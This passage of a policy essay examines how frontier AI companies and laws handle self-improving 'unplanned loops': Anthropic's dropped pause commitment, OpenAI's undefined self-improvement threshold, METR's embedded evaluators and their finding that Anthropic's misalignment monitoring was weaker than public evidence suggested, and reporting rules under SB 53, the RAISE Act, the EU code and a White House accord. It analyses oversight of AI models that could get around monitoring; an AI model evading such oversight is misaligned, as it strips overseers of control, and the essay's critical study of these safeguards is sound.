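Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The Next Web reported in November that the organisers of a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" had cited this decision.

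In Conitzer's terms, Anthropic's argument works if the danger is mostly shared and its rivals are likely to go ahead, but not if the risks are large and add up. In that case, a company that stops makes everyone safer, including itself. Both are probably partly true. But an unconditional promise to pause was also useful against an unplanned loop, since it would have obliged the company to stop before anyone had worked out what competitors were doing.

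OpenAI's framework still commits it to halt development if a model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement, until the company's safeguards meet a matching standard. According to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, the framework never defines that standard. The essay also found that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an outside evaluator, while biology and hacking each had at least two. OpenAI would therefore decide by itself whether it had to stop, and a great deal of money would depend on its decision.

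Mowshowitz expects companies to take their thresholds seriously but not literally. A company would act on an obviously dangerous model even if it stayed below a threshold, but would reword or otherwise get around a threshold that a seemingly harmless model had technically crossed. That kind of judgment may have worked so far, but an unplanned loop is likely to look harmless when it first crosses a threshold.

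Anthropic has proposed outside inspection as a partial substitute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that every frontier company should give a team of embedded evaluators lasting, employee-like access so that they could verify commitments and report incidents. He said Anthropic would do so without waiting for the others. Akinai (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff had begun to receive such access by mid-October, along with company hardware and office space. Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis that the METR staff publish.

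Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives them. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR's later publications are some evidence that it can still reach unwelcome conclusions, such as its November finding about Anthropic's early warning threshold. But METR cannot order Anthropic to stop a training run, so Gyges's objection about authority remains.

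METR wrote its October review of Anthropic's August risk report under the older arrangement, which allowed Anthropic to veto or redact the review, though it did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low in July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the report's public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

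The review was about misaligned models and did not look for unplanned loops, but a company would use much of the same monitoring to find one. If the risk is low mainly because models have limited ability, a process that raises their ability unnoticed removes that protection without warning. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, could also have asked for an external review of the report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not.

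### What the laws and the White House Accord require

No law in California, New York or the EU forbids an AI system from helping to build its successor. Delaney and colleagues explain that under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a frontier developer must consider whether its safeguards are adequate before it uses a model extensively inside the company. The developer must also publish a framework that covers the risk of a model getting around oversight. It has to follow that framework, and a regulator can take action if it doesn't.

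These rules on internal use cover systems that the public never sees. Anthropic's August report describes one called Model 2, which the company intends to use only internally. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

The EU comes closest to addressing automated research directly. Its code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk that signatories must assess. Signatories must also tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model, including any use in developing other models. This could reveal a loop if the company knows about it. But the code binds only its signatories, and the AI Act doesn't specify whether it covers purely internal use.

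The reporting deadlines are fairly short. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code allows two to 15 days, depending on severity. A model that has become better at AI research without anyone noticing might not count as an incident under either. The forecasting company is also probably too small for the American laws to cover it.

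The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is voluntary. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could require training records, new tests of each successor and a named person with the power to stop a run. An auditor could check all three without judging how dangerous a model is.
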